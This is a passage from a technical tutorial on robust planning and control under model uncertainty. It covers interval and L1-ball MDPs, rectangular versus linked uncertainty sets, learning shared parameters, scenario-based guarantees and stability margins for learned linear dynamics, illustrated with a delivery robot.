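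| Next state | Value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | [0.80, 0.95] | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Recoverable | 0.6 | [0.03, 0.15] | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Hazard | 0 | [0.01, 0.08] | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The robust value of the action is $0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.12 = 0.872$. The best case uses the same procedure with the list reversed. The goal receives 0.15 of the budget and the recoverable state receives the remaining 0.01, so the value is $0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.04 = 0.974$.

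The gap of 0.102 between these two values comes from not knowing the true model. The best case is still 0.026 short of 1 because, even under the most favorable model, the robot has a 1% chance of hitting the hazard at once and a 4% chance of landing in the recoverable state, from which it fails 40% of the time. The true risk from chance alone may well be higher than 0.026, since the true model could be anywhere in the set.

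Because the probabilities must sum to one, there is a limit to how low the worst-case value can be. If the goal and the recoverable state could both be at their lower bounds, the value would be only 0.818. But even with the hazard at its upper bound, the three probabilities would then sum to 0.91, so the remaining 0.09 must go to the goal or the recoverable state.

In a full plan, the value of the recoverable state comes from the same calculation one step later, and may itself be an interval. If the robot recovered with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the worst case above would stay at 0.872, but the best case would rise to 0.982. Ignorance about a later step therefore widens the range of values at every state that can lead there.

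The planner therefore can't sort the states just once, because the right order depends on values it hasn't computed yet. Dean and colleagues sorted the states by their current estimated values, ran one round of ordinary value iteration, and repeated both steps. They report that the estimates converge, and that the resulting policy achieves at least its computed lower bound in every MDP consistent with the intervals. No other policy has a higher lower bound. These results were for discounted reward, which gives less weight to later rewards. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the methods to the probability of reaching a goal, the usual form of a safety requirement.

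The procedure lets nature pick different probabilities each time the robot returns to the same state, although a real environment would often keep them fixed. According to the survey by Suilen and colleagues, this makes no difference for reward maximization in interval MDPs. If the robot and nature both choose based only on the current state, the robust value is the same whether or not nature must keep its choice fixed.

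A planner also needs a stopping rule. If it starts from zeros, its estimates of the success probability rise towards the robust value from below, so stopping early makes the margin too small rather than too large. To estimate the remaining error, it can run a second calculation down from 1. But Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which the upper estimate never falls below 1 while the lower one settles at 0.1. They fix this by multiplying the upper estimate by a factor slightly below 1 in every round. They prove that the reported value then never exceeds the true robust value, and that it comes as close as desired when the factor is close enough to 1.

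### Bounding a whole distribution at once

Intervals bound each probability on its own. The main alternative for counted data is to bound the total error of the distribution at each state and action. An L1 ball contains every distribution $p$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} \big|p(s') - \hat{P}(s,a,s')\big| \le d,$$

where $d$ is the radius. The usual choice of radius comes from an inequality by Weissman and colleagues. With $m$ possible next states, it is

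$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^m-2}{\gamma}}.$$

Sorting the next states by value solves nature's problem here too. Nature raises the probability of the lowest-value state by up to $d/2$ and lowers the probabilities of the highest-value states by the same total.

Whether Hoeffding intervals or an L1 ball gives the better margin depends on how many of the possible next states are bad. Suppose an action has ten possible next states, each seen 100 times in 1,000 trials, and the total allowed error probability is 0.05. The Hoeffding interval for each next state's probability then has a half-width of 0.055, while the L1 ball allows at most 0.070 of probability in total to move between next states.

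If five of the ten next states are failures, the observed success rate is 0.50. With intervals, nature can raise the probability of all five failures by 0.055 each, so the worst-case success rate is 0.23. With the L1 ball, it is 0.43. The intervals are so pessimistic because they allow all ten errors to reach their limits together in the directions that hurt the agent, which random sampling would hardly ever produce. If only one of the ten states is a failure, the ball is more pessimistic. Nature can raise that failure's probability by 0.055 with intervals and by 0.070 with the ball, so the worst-case success rates are 0.845 and 0.83.

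An L1 ball suits an action whose outcomes spread over many states with different values, while intervals suit an action with a single rare hazard. Both sets contain the true distribution with the required probability, so they are equally correct.

### When a lower bound is zero

A robot can push a door as often as it likes, and the probability that a push opens the door is known only to lie in an interval. If the interval is [0.001, 1], the robot will eventually get through even in the worst case, so its robust value, the worst-case probability of getting through, is 1. Lowering the lower bound by 0.001, to 0, reduces the robust value to 0, because the door might then never open.

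Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a positive lower bound or is impossible. In a stable model, nature can make a transition rare but can't remove it, so every model in the set has the same transition graph. In an unstable model, nature can also remove some transitions, so the graph can differ between models in the set.

An unstable model causes little difficulty when computing the probability of reaching a goal. Schnitzer and colleagues note that robust value iteration directly handles intervals that include zero, and in the door example it correctly returns 0. Problems arise with requirements about behavior that goes on indefinitely, such as "visit the charging station again and again". Engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A standard method for such requirements first finds the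 states from which success is certain, then maximizes the probability of reaching one of them.

The standard method can choose the wrong action in an unstable model. Bahmani and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first has a 1/3 probability of reaching a state where success is certain, and otherwise fails. With the second, nature can return the agent to its starting state any number of times. If nature does so forever, the agent has met the requirement, and always choosing the second action guarantees success with probability at least 2/3. But nature can also keep the agent from ever reaching the state where success is certain, so the standard method chooses the first action, which halves the guaranteed probability of success. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the standard method is correct for stable models, but unstable ones require methods for two-player games, which are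 slower.

The common remedy is to replace every lower bound of zero with a tiny positive number. As Schnitzer and colleagues explain, this presupposes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. In an unchanging environment, observing a transition once is enough to justify the replacement, because something that has happened can't have a probability of zero. Without an observation, the positive bound is a guess. If the door is in fact locked, the robust value of 1 is invalid, however small the bound used to compute it.

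The opposite mistake is to treat a transition as impossible because it has never occurred. Bahmani and colleagues state that models learned from an agent's experience are naturally stable, since every observed transition has a positive probability. This holds only if the learner leaves out transitions it has not observed. A hazard that did not occur in 100 trials may still have a probability of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence, and a safety margin based on a model without that hazard does not account for it. In a safety application, the assumption of stability should therefore be based on knowledge of the system, not on the fact that a transition is missing from the data.

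### Software for interval models

PRISM and Storm are the best-known programs for these calculations. Both are probabilistic model checkers, which compute the probability that a model meets a formally stated requirement. When Suilen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, both could check basic interval MDPs. PRISM had somewhat better support for writing such models, and Storm was stronger on parametric MDPs, whose transition probabilities are formulas with shared unknowns. Suilen and colleagues called for support for L1 balls and for more objectives, including discounted reward and temporal logic.

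More specialized programs cover part of this. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a Julia package, runs robust value iteration for goal-reaching and discounted-reward problems. Its policies may depend on the time step as well as the state, so a robot with three steps left can act differently from one with thirty. Bahmani and colleagues wrote a program that checks temporal-logic requirements on stable models, and tested it on models of a drone and a space shuttle. The largest drone model had only 2,430 states but 14.9 million transitions. One of the slowest requirements to check was that the drone reach its target region and stay there without ever getting stuck.

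### Learning the intervals while acting

The calculations so far used data collected before planning began. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that alternates between planning and collecting data. The agent computes a robust policy from its current intervals. If the guaranteed value is too low, it gathers more data, updates the intervals and plans again. The process can stop at any time with a robust policy available.

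While gathering data, the agent follows a policy that assumes the best case in each interval, which draws it towards actions with wide intervals that allow good outcomes. It then delivers a separate policy that assumes the worst case.

Besides Hoeffding intervals, Suilen and colleagues use an updating rule with no error rate. Every uncertain transition starts with an interval of almost [0, 1] and with two weights, set to 5 and 10 in the experiments. The weights express how many earlier trials the starting interval should count for. If $k$ of $N$ new trials end in the state in question, the new bounds are

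$$\underline{P}' = \frac{n\,\underline{P} + k}{n + N}, \qquad \overline{P}' = \frac{n\,\overline{P} + k}{n + N}.$$

The weight $n$ is the larger of the two if the new data agree with the current intervals. If an observed fraction falls outside its interval, the smaller weight applies to the affected bounds, so the new data have more influence on them. Both weights then grow by $N$.

On the short route, 19 successes in 20 trips change the starting interval to [0.63, 0.97], and the weights become 25 and 30. If only 10 of the next 20 trips succeed, the observed fraction of 0.50 is outside the interval, so the rule uses the weight of 25, and the new interval is [0.57, 0.76]. The agent can therefore correct an interval that turns out to be wrong, because the new interval can include rates that the old one excluded.

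The rule's intervals are too narrow for large samples. With n trials, their width shrinks as 1/n, but the error of an estimate shrinks only as 1/√n. For the 2,000 trials on the long route, the rule gives an interval of about [0.915, 0.920], which is narrower than one standard deviation of the estimate. If the true rate is close to 0.92, an interval computed this way would contain it only about 30% of the time, compared with at least 97.5% for the Hoeffding interval. When the true rate is below the lower bound, the gap is usually less than a percentage point. That hardly matters for one trip, but such errors add up over a plan with many steps.

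Suilen and colleagues tested both kinds of interval on six small problems, with 100 repetitions each. They compared the intervals with a planner that used a single best estimate of each probability, and with a version of UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also keeps a set of plausible models. In every test, the agent knew from the start which transitions were possible.

| Problem | What the agent has to do |
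|---|---|
| Chain | Advance through 30 states in as few steps as possible, where a failed step sends it back to the start |
| Aircraft | Pass an oncoming aircraft without a collision |
| Grid | Cross a slippery 10-by-10 floor with traps |
| Bandit | Find the best of 99 actions with success rates from 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Betting (two versions) | Maximize its coins over six bets, with a winning probability of 0.8 or 0.2 |

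The agent with the updating rule was the first to find an optimal policy on every problem, though the Hoeffding intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. UCRL2 was the slowest. On the chain, all three interval methods at some point chose wrong actions and got worse, probably because of a bad estimate late in the chain. The updating rule and the Hoeffding intervals needed about 100 runs through the problem to recover, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000.

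Suilen and colleagues' second measure, which matters more for a safety margin, compares the value each method predicted with the value its policy achieved in the true environment. The planner with single estimates often predicted more than its policy achieved. In the betting game with bad odds, it was also the only one to choose poor bets, and it took almost 10,000 games to stop. The interval methods predicted less than their policies achieved, with some exceptions. Such exceptions are unsurprising for the updating rule, given how narrow its intervals become.

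The updating rule's main advantage is in environments that change. To test this, Suilen and colleagues swapped the success and failure probabilities on the chain after 100 to 100,000 runs, so that the best action became the worst. They left out the Hoeffding intervals because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that all trials come from the same distribution. They also capped the updating rule's weights to keep old data from outweighing new data, however long the agent had been running. Only the agent with the updating rule found the optimal policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. In a stable environment, however, a lower cap slows the agent down because it discounts data that are still valid.

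The agent could detect the change only by continuing to try actions it had estimated to be inferior. It followed its exploration policy 80% of the time and otherwise acted at random. Without this randomness it adapted less well, especially on the chain. A bad random action in a simulated chain adds a few steps, but it may be too risky for a robot carrying a parcel. Until enough new trials have come in, the intervals still describe the old environment, so the agent may be relying on a safety margin that no longer exists.

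## Linked errors and excessive caution

In an interval MDP, the transition probabilities can take their worst values at every state at the same time. In a real environment, one unknown quantity, such as the friction of a floor or the strength of the wind, often affects many transitions, so the worst value at one state may rule out the worst value at another. A planner that ignores this link still computes a valid lower bound, but the bound can be so low that the planner rejects a safe plan.

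Suppose the delivery robot must cross two streets at a junction with a single traffic light. The light is green for the first street a fraction $p$ of the time and for the second street the rest of the time. The robot crosses the first street on the way out and the second on the way back, hours later, and it stays on schedule only if the light is green at both crossings. The probability of staying on schedule is $p(1-p)$. The robot has only a range for $p$, from 0.3 to 0.7.

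An interval MDP lets the probability of a green light at each crossing take any value in [0.3, 0.7], independently of the other. The worst case is 0.3 at both crossings, so the robust value is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. But no light can behave like this, because a light that is green for the first street 30% of the time is green for the second street 70% of the time. If a single $p$ determines both probabilities, the value is $p(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.3$ or $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.21. The best case also falls, from 0.49 to 0.25, so the range of possible values shrinks from 0.40 to 0.04.

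The lower figure can change what the robot does. If the robot has a known probability of 0.15 of arriving on time by a detour over a footbridge, the interval planner takes the footbridge, although the junction is better for every possible $p$.

Separate worst cases can give the correct answer. If both crossings succeeded with probability $p$, then $p = 0.3$ would be the worst value for each, and 0.09 would be correct. The calculation is too pessimistic when a value that hurts the robot at one state helps it at another, or when the errors at different states are independent, since independent errors would hardly ever all reach their limits together.

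### Rectangular and non-rectangular sets

The full term for the rectangular sets of the previous section is (s,a)-rectangular. Such a set is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{U}_{(s,a)}.$$

Intervals and L1 balls both have this form. A set is s-rectangular if it is a product of one set per state, so one unknown can affect several actions in the same state but cannot affect different states. If errors at different states are linked, as they are at the junction, the set is non-rectangular.

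When actions share an unknown parameter, the robust value depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing that parameter. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Their figures correspond to two possible next states, worth 50 and 100. Action $a$ leads to the poorer state with probability $x$, and action $b$ leads to the richer state with the same probability, where $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action first, it sets $x$ to 0.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so the agent's expected value is 55 for either action. If nature must set $x$ without seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent's expected value is 75.

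To secure the 75, the agent has to flip a coin. If it always took $a$, nature could respond by setting $x$ to 0.9, which would leave the agent with 55 again. With a coin flip, the agent gets 55 or 95 with equal probability at $x = 0.9$, an average of 75, and the average is the same for every other $x$. The coin replaces ignorance about $x$ with randomness that the agent creates, so the 75 is only an average over flips. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that such policies can be hard to justify in practice, for example if the actions are medical treatments.

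No one is actually watching the robot, so whether the right value is 55 or 75 depends on the physics. It is 75 if $x$ is a single quantity that affects both actions, and 55 if each action has its own unknown probability and the two probabilities only share the same interval.

Memory can help the agent too. In an example by Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. For the figures here, I discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. An agent without memory can do no better than flip a coin every time, for a robust value of 2.37. An agent with memory flips a coin once, sees what happens, and chooses correctly from then on, for a value of 4.29.

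These values change with the uncertainty set. Suppose one action can give the reward with any probability $p$ from 0 to 1, and the other gives it with probability $1-p$. The worst case is then $p = 0.5$, which leaves the agent nothing to learn, so memory no longer raises the value above 2.37. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, both actions can be worthless in the worst case, and the value is 0. For a single bet, the trick coin and the coin with an unknown bias had the same worst case, but over repeated bets their worst-case values differ by almost as much as the value of the coin-flipping policy.

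The table shows how this generalizes, using results that Suilen and colleagues credit to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). The results apply to discounted reward when nature must keep its choice fixed. A set of models is convex if every mixture of two models in the set is also in the set. "Evaluation" means computing the worst-case value of a given policy, and "NP-hard" means that no known algorithm can do this in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

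| Uncertainty set | Convex? | Kind of policy that may be needed | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Yes | One fixed action per state | Polynomial |
| s-rectangular | Yes | Fixed odds for the actions in each state | Polynomial |
| Non-rectangular | Yes | Random, and dependent on the history | NP-hard |
| (s,a)-rectangular | No | One fixed action per state | NP-hard |
| s-rectangular | No | Random, and dependent on the history | NP-hard |
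| Non-rectangular | No | Random, and dependent on the history | NP-hard |

The uncertainty set in the two-action example is s-rectangular, but memory helps when $p$ can only be 0 or 1 because the set is not convex. Allowing $p$ to take any value in between makes the set convex, and choosing actions with fixed probabilities is then enough.

### What dynamic programming requires

Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, solves a long problem one state at a time. When applied to a linked set, it gives the robust value for the smallest rectangular set that contains the linked one. At the junction, the linked set is a line on which the two success probabilities sum to 1. The smallest rectangular set that contains this line is the square of all pairs with both probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and the worst corner of that square produces the 0.09.

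For any convex set that isn't rectangular, some choice of rewards and starting states makes the state-by-state answer too low. In this sense, rectangularity is the weakest assumption under which dynamic programming is always exact. In his notes, Grand-Clément classes it as minimal both for this purpose and for the existence of a uniformly optimal policy, meaning one that is best for every distribution of starting states. With linked errors, such a policy may not exist even if the agent can use its whole history. Nature has to make one choice for all states, so the choice that is worst for the agent depends on where the agent is likely to start, and the agent's best reply may too.

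Some non-rectangular sets limit how often the transition probabilities may deviate from the nominal model. Grand-Clément includes one called "lightning does not strike twice". On the ten-leg route from the first section, lowering the survival rate of every leg from 0.99 to 0.98 made the plan fail the requirement of 0.85. If only two legs may be lowered, the robot arrives with probability 0.89, which meets the requirement. Such a limit makes sense if the legs fail for unrelated reasons, but not if one wet day could affect all ten.

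### Fixed and changing probabilities

The modeler also has to specify whether nature may change its choice when the agent returns to a state. Under static uncertainty, nature chooses the probabilities once and has to use them on every visit, while under dynamic uncertainty it may choose again each time. The distinction only matters if the agent can return to a state. Suilen and colleagues trace it to Iyengar and, independently, to Nilim and El Ghaoui.

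The earlier result that both versions give the same robust value in interval MDPs extends to every (s,a)-rectangular set, because nature's worst choice depends on the values of the possible next states. If those values are the same on every visit, so is the worst choice, and allowing nature to change it between visits does not change the robust value.

The two versions can differ for other sets. In the two-action example, memory helps the agent only because the rewarding action stays the same. If nature could swap the actions between visits, the agent could not use the first result to predict the next, and the value would fall from 4.29 to 2.37.

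A similar loss can occur in an interval MDP when the task requires memory. Suppose the robot must collect a parcel from one room and take it to another. A planner usually tracks the robot's progress by making two copies of every state, one for before the pickup and one for after. Each stretch of corridor then has a separate interval in each copy, so nature can choose different slip rates for the same floor. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, note that adding memory in this way moves the model from static to dynamic uncertainty and makes its performance bounds overly conservative.

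When only a few complete models are possible, the agent can list them. Suilen and colleagues call this a multi-environment MDP. The earlier building, whose floor is either always wet or always dry, is an example. The same environment applies throughout, with no mixing between environments, so the robot can learn from its first few slips which building it is in. But planning is difficult even for short lists. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, finding the best robust policy that uses no memory is NP-hard for just two environments, even if the agent knows both exactly.

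### Learning the shared parameters

If an engineer knows how the errors are linked, a parametric MDP can express the link through formulas that share parameters, such as $p$ and $1-p$ at the junction. The engineer knows the formulas but not the values of the parameters.

The simplest use of such a model is to pool data. If ten legs of a route have the same formula and the robot has tried each leg 200 times, it can treat the results as 2,000 trials of one probability. This method, called parameter tying, also divides the allowed error among fewer intervals. It doesn't help if the formulas differ, even if they share a parameter.

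Schnitzer and colleagues extended the idea to different formulas in their 2026 work on parameter learning. They compute an interval for each formula from the pooled counts, then keep only the parameter values that agree with all the intervals. Suppose the data put both $p$ and $1-p$ between 0.4 and 0.7. The interval for $1-p$ implies that $p$ is at most 0.6, so $p$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the allowed error is divided among the original intervals, the remaining region contains the true parameters with the required probability.

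The main illustration is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, the probability of contact is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the engineer knows the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ but not the reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. An interval for the contact rate at one position restricts the reliabilities to a strip in the plane. Strips from several positions overlap in a small region, which limits the contact rate everywhere, including at positions where the rover has never tried to communicate. An ordinary interval MDP would give those untried positions the interval [0, 1].

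Finding the best policy for this set is NP-hard in general because the set is non-rectangular. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace it with larger sets that are easier to optimize over. Each larger set contains the original, so the guarantee remains valid.

| Set used for planning | What nature may do | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Choose parameters from the region separately for each state and action | An optimization for each state and action in every round of value iteration |
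| By formula | Choose each transition probability from the range its formula takes over the region | Two optimizations per formula, once |
| By parameter | Choose each transition probability from the range its formula takes when every parameter varies separately | Two optimizations per parameter, once |

If the formulas are linear, these optimizations are linear programs, which standard software solves quickly. If a formula multiplies parameters, Schnitzer and colleagues replace the products with linear bounds, which enlarges the set a little.

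Projecting the uncertainty set onto each parameter separately can be worse than keeping the original set. Suppose two parameters could each be anything from 0 to 1, but the data show that their average is exactly 0.5. If the planner keeps only the range of each parameter, it loses this information and has to allow for any average from 0 to 1.

All three sets still let nature choose separately at different states, so none of them would raise the robust value above 0.09 at the original junction, where $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The method narrows the intervals, and its projection rules out parameter values that contradict some of the data, but the planner still allows nature to use $p = 0.3$ at one crossing and $p = 0.7$ at the other.

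That improvement can be very large. Schnitzer and colleagues tested the sets on six simulated problems, with 100,000 runs under random actions and a confidence level of 99.9%. They computed the worst and best values that each set allows for the policy that is optimal in the true model. The table compares ordinary intervals, already improved by parameter tying, with the set by formula, on the largest version of each problem that the set by formula could handle.

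| Problem | Quantity | Tied intervals | After projection | Range narrower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Probability of passing safely | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 3 |
| Mars rover | Probability of success | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 | 24 |
| Betting game | Expected coins | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 27 |
| Two parallel betting games | Expected coins | 26.4 to 40.6 | 31.1 to 32.9 | 8 |
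| Customer engagement | Expected cost | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 | 2.5 |
| Underwater glider | Expected time to the goal | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 | Over 60,000 |

The rover's result matters most for a safety margin. With tied intervals, the guaranteed probability of success is 0, so the policy fails any requirement. Projection raises it to about 0.60 using the same data. The model has 9.6 million transitions but only 1,543 different formulas and six parameters, so most of the apparent uncertainty about separate transitions came from uncertainty about a few shared quantities. In the customer problem, whose transitions use only 61 formulas, parameter tying had already pooled most of the data, which left less for projection to improve.

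The set by formula took about 38 minutes on the large rover problem, against 36 for the tied intervals. The local set, which is never looser, ran out of time after two hours. On the large aircraft problem, the local set finished in 74 minutes instead of 15 and raised the guaranteed probability from 0.754 to 0.769. The set by formula also ran out of time on a longer version of the parallel betting games, which had 185,209 different formulas. The set by parameter was erratic. On a small version of the customer problem, its worst-case cost was 5,422, compared with 49.3 for the tied intervals.

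Schnitzer and colleagues also tested smaller versions of the problems in which the agent chose where to gather data as it learned. The agent reached the same guarantee with up to about ten times fewer runs when it used the local set instead of tied intervals.

### Sampling whole environments

The rover's parameters are unknown but fixed. But a drone flown on a different day each time faces new wind conditions, and its operator may have no formula for how wind affects each transition. Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) address this case. They assume that each day's conditions come from an unknown probability distribution, and that the agent can practice in a sample of environments drawn from it.

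The method uses some of the sampled environments to learn a policy and keeps the others to test it. In each test environment, it learns an interval MDP from trial runs and computes a lower bound on the policy's performance. The lowest of these bounds becomes the guarantee. Scenario optimization, a statistical technique, then gives an upper bound on the risk, which is the probability that the policy will perform worse than the guarantee in a new environment.

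If more than 1.5% of all environments were worse than the guarantee, a sample of 300 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The actual risk bound is higher than 1.5% because the performance in each test environment is an estimate, and a few of the 300 lower bounds may be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues allow for this and report a risk bound of 2.7% at 99% confidence for 300 test environments.

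For a drone that had to reach its target without hitting an obstacle, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.710. The policy's lowest true probability of success in the sampled environments was 0.711, so the interval MDPs added almost no excess caution. In 1,000 new environments, the policy fell below the guarantee in only 0.3% of cases. An operator who finds the guarantee too low can raise it by discarding the worst test environments, but this also increases the risk of falling below it. With the worst ten discarded, the bound on that risk rose to 7.5%, and the observed rate was 5.7%.

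This method handles linked errors without a formula, because each test environment is a single consistent world. With a sample of 300 junctions, the robot would test its plan at one real light after another, and no light would be unfavorable to both streets in the way the interval model allows. Some pessimism remains in each interval MDP, but it shrinks with more trial runs. Merging the intervals from all training environments to learn a policy can still make it too cautious, so Schnitzer and colleagues also tried a reinforcement learning method that trains directly for the worst environments. The certificate is valid for either kind of policy.

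However, this guarantee is weaker than one for an uncertainty set, because it allows a small share of environments to be worse and doesn't limit how much worse. It also requires far more data. Schnitzer and colleagues used up to a million runs in each environment, which is feasible in a simulator but not with a real drone. The new environments must also come from the same distribution as the sample, so a guarantee based on 300 summer days doesn't cover a flight in winter.

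### When the assumed link is wrong

A parametric model needs less data because it makes a stronger assumption. If the formulas are wrong, the projection can remove the true environment from the set. Suppose the engineer doesn't know that the traffic light at the junction is red for both streets 20% of the time. Each street has a green light 40% of the time, so the robot finds both green with probability 0.16, below the required 0.20.

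Suppose the data give an interval of [0.25, 0.55] for each street. Both intervals contain the true value of 0.40, and an ordinary interval MDP gives a robust value of 0.06, which is low but valid. If the planner assumes that the two shares sum to 1, only values of $p$ between 0.45 and 0.55 fit both intervals. The robust value rises to 0.25, or to 0.20 if nature may still choose separately at each crossing. In both cases the plan appears to meet the requirement but doesn't.

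More data would expose this mistake. With intervals of [0.35, 0.45], no value of $p$ fits both streets, so the region is empty. Schnitzer and colleagues show that if the formulas are right, this happens with probability at most the total allowed error. They therefore treat an empty region as evidence against the formulas and go back to the ordinary intervals. An interval MDP can't give this warning because it contains no assumed link that the data could contradict.

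But the check detects a conflict between the data and the formulas only when the region is empty. Until then, a growing conflict shrinks the region, which looks like better knowledge. At the junction, the region would be narrowest, and the planner's estimated uncertainty lowest, just before the region became empty. An engineer who sees a region much narrower than the separate intervals should therefore check the formulas before relying on the margin. The benchmark results don't show how often this problem occurs, because the simulated data came from the same formulas that the planner assumed.

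The check may not work at all for transitions the agent has never tried, such as those on the loading ramp. If a formula for grip is right on gentle slopes but wrong on steep ones, the region will never become empty while the robot stays off the ramp.

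## Robust control of continuous systems with learned dynamics

A finite MDP suits decisions such as which route to take. Steering along the route is a different problem, because the robot's position and speed vary continuously. Control engineers usually describe such motion with a linear model:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ (such as position and speed), $u_t$ is the control input (such as motor force) and $w_t$ is random noise, which is aleatoric. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes without input, and $B$ describes the effect of the input. If an engineer has estimated $A$ and $B$ from data, the estimation errors are epistemic, and the uncertainty set contains every pair of matrices close enough to the estimates.

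### Noise and model error

Suppose the delivery robot follows a line down the middle of a corridor whose floor is highest along that line. The state $x$ is its distance from the line in centimeters. Without steering, the slope increases this distance by 10% per time step, so $a = 1.1$. The robot steers back by 0.3 times the distance, so $b = 1$ and $u = -0.3x$, and the result is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + w_t.$$

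If the noise never exceeds 1 cm per step, a robot that starts on the line never strays more than $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ cm from it. Doubling the noise limit doubles this distance to 10 cm, and any finite limit on the noise gives a finite limit on the distance.

An error in $a$ can remove the limit. If the true value is 1.2, each step multiplies the distance by 0.9 and the limit rises to 10 cm. At 1.3 the factor is 1, and there is no limit. At 1.35 the factor is 1.05, so a robot that starts 1 cm off the line is more than 130 cm off it after 100 steps, even without noise.

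*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, describes a way to handle both together. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the errors in the estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, the true system follows

$$x_{t+1} = \hat A x_t + \hat B u_t + \tilde w_t, \qquad \tilde w_t = \Delta_A x_t + \Delta_B u_t + w_t.$$

The combined disturbance $\tilde w$ is bounded only if $x$ and $u$ are, because the part due to model error grows with them. Model predictive control can enforce bounds on both. It plans several steps ahead, applies the first input and then plans again. Its robust versions keep the planned path far enough from every limit that no possible $\tilde w$ can push the system past it.

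### Stability margins

A system is stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. A stability margin measures how far the true system can differ from the model and remain stable. Unlike the safety margin, it doesn't involve a required probability of success, and it doesn't measure how large the model error is.

The gain margin is the range of factors by which the effect of the input can change without making the system unstable. If the steering is $m$ times as strong as in the model, the robot's factor is $1.1 - 0.3m$, which lies between −1 and 1 for every $m$ between 1/3 and 7. The robot therefore remains stable even if the steering loses almost two thirds of its strength or becomes almost seven times as strong.

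The phase margin measures tolerance to delay. Engineers express it as an angle because the same delay shifts a fast oscillation by more of its cycle than a slow one. The critical oscillation is the one that passes through the steering loop with its strength unchanged. For the robot, this oscillation repeats about every 23 steps, so each step of delay uses up 15.5 degrees of the robot's 63-degree phase margin. The robot remains stable if its sensor readings arrive four steps late, but not five.

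Gain and phase margins each consider one type of error. A norm bound covers all errors up to a given size. Suppose the model error changes the robot's factor by at most $\Delta$, and let $X$ be the largest distance reached so far. The combined disturbance is then at most $1 + \Delta X$. The steering loop turns a disturbance into a distance at most five times as large, so

$$X \le 5(1 + \Delta X), \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1 - 5\Delta)X \le 5.$$

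This limits $X$ only if $5\Delta < 1$. The size of the error times the amplification of the loop must be less than 1, which is the small-gain condition. For a controller $u = Kx$ and matrices instead of single numbers, it reads

$$\big\|(\Delta_A + \Delta_B K)(zI - \hat A - \hat B K)^{-1}\big\|_\infty < 1,$$

where the norm is the greatest factor by which the expression can amplify an oscillation of any frequency.

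If the robot's estimates of $a$ and $b$ are each off by at most 0.1, $\Delta$ is at most $0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.13$. Multiplying this by 5 gives 0.65, so the robot is stable for every model in the set. With errors of up to 0.2, the product is 1.3 and the condition fails.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it ignores the direction of the error. If the true $a$ is 0.6 instead of 1.1, the factor is 0.3 and the robot returns to the line faster than expected, but the condition rejects any set that allows an error this large. Engineers who know more about the structure of the errors can use less cautious methods, but these are much harder to compute. The same trade-off arises in an MDP when transition probabilities are linked.

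### Optimal for noise, fragile to model error

A standard way to choose $K$ is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It minimizes the long-run average of $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weigh deviations against control effort. If the agent observes the full state, the best $K$ depends on $A$ and $B$ but not on the strength of the noise. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the long-run average but leaves $K$ unchanged.

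Continuous-time LQR also has good stability margins. Safonov and Athans showed that the system remains stable if the input's effect falls to half its modeled strength or grows without limit, and that the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

Often the agent has only noisy measurements of part of the state. It then uses a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by combining the model's predictions with the measurements, and applies the LQR controller to the estimate. This combination, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, has the lowest possible average cost under Gaussian noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

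The proof is a system with two state variables, one input and one noisy measurement. Let $q$ be the weight on deviations and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise that disturbs the state, and define $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. If the true effect of the input is $m$ times the modeled one, the system can be stable only if

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

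With $q = \sigma = 1$, this range runs from 0.875 to 1.056. With both at 1,000, it runs from 0.972 to 1.0009, so an input 0.1% stronger than modeled makes the system unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ shrink the range towards zero width.

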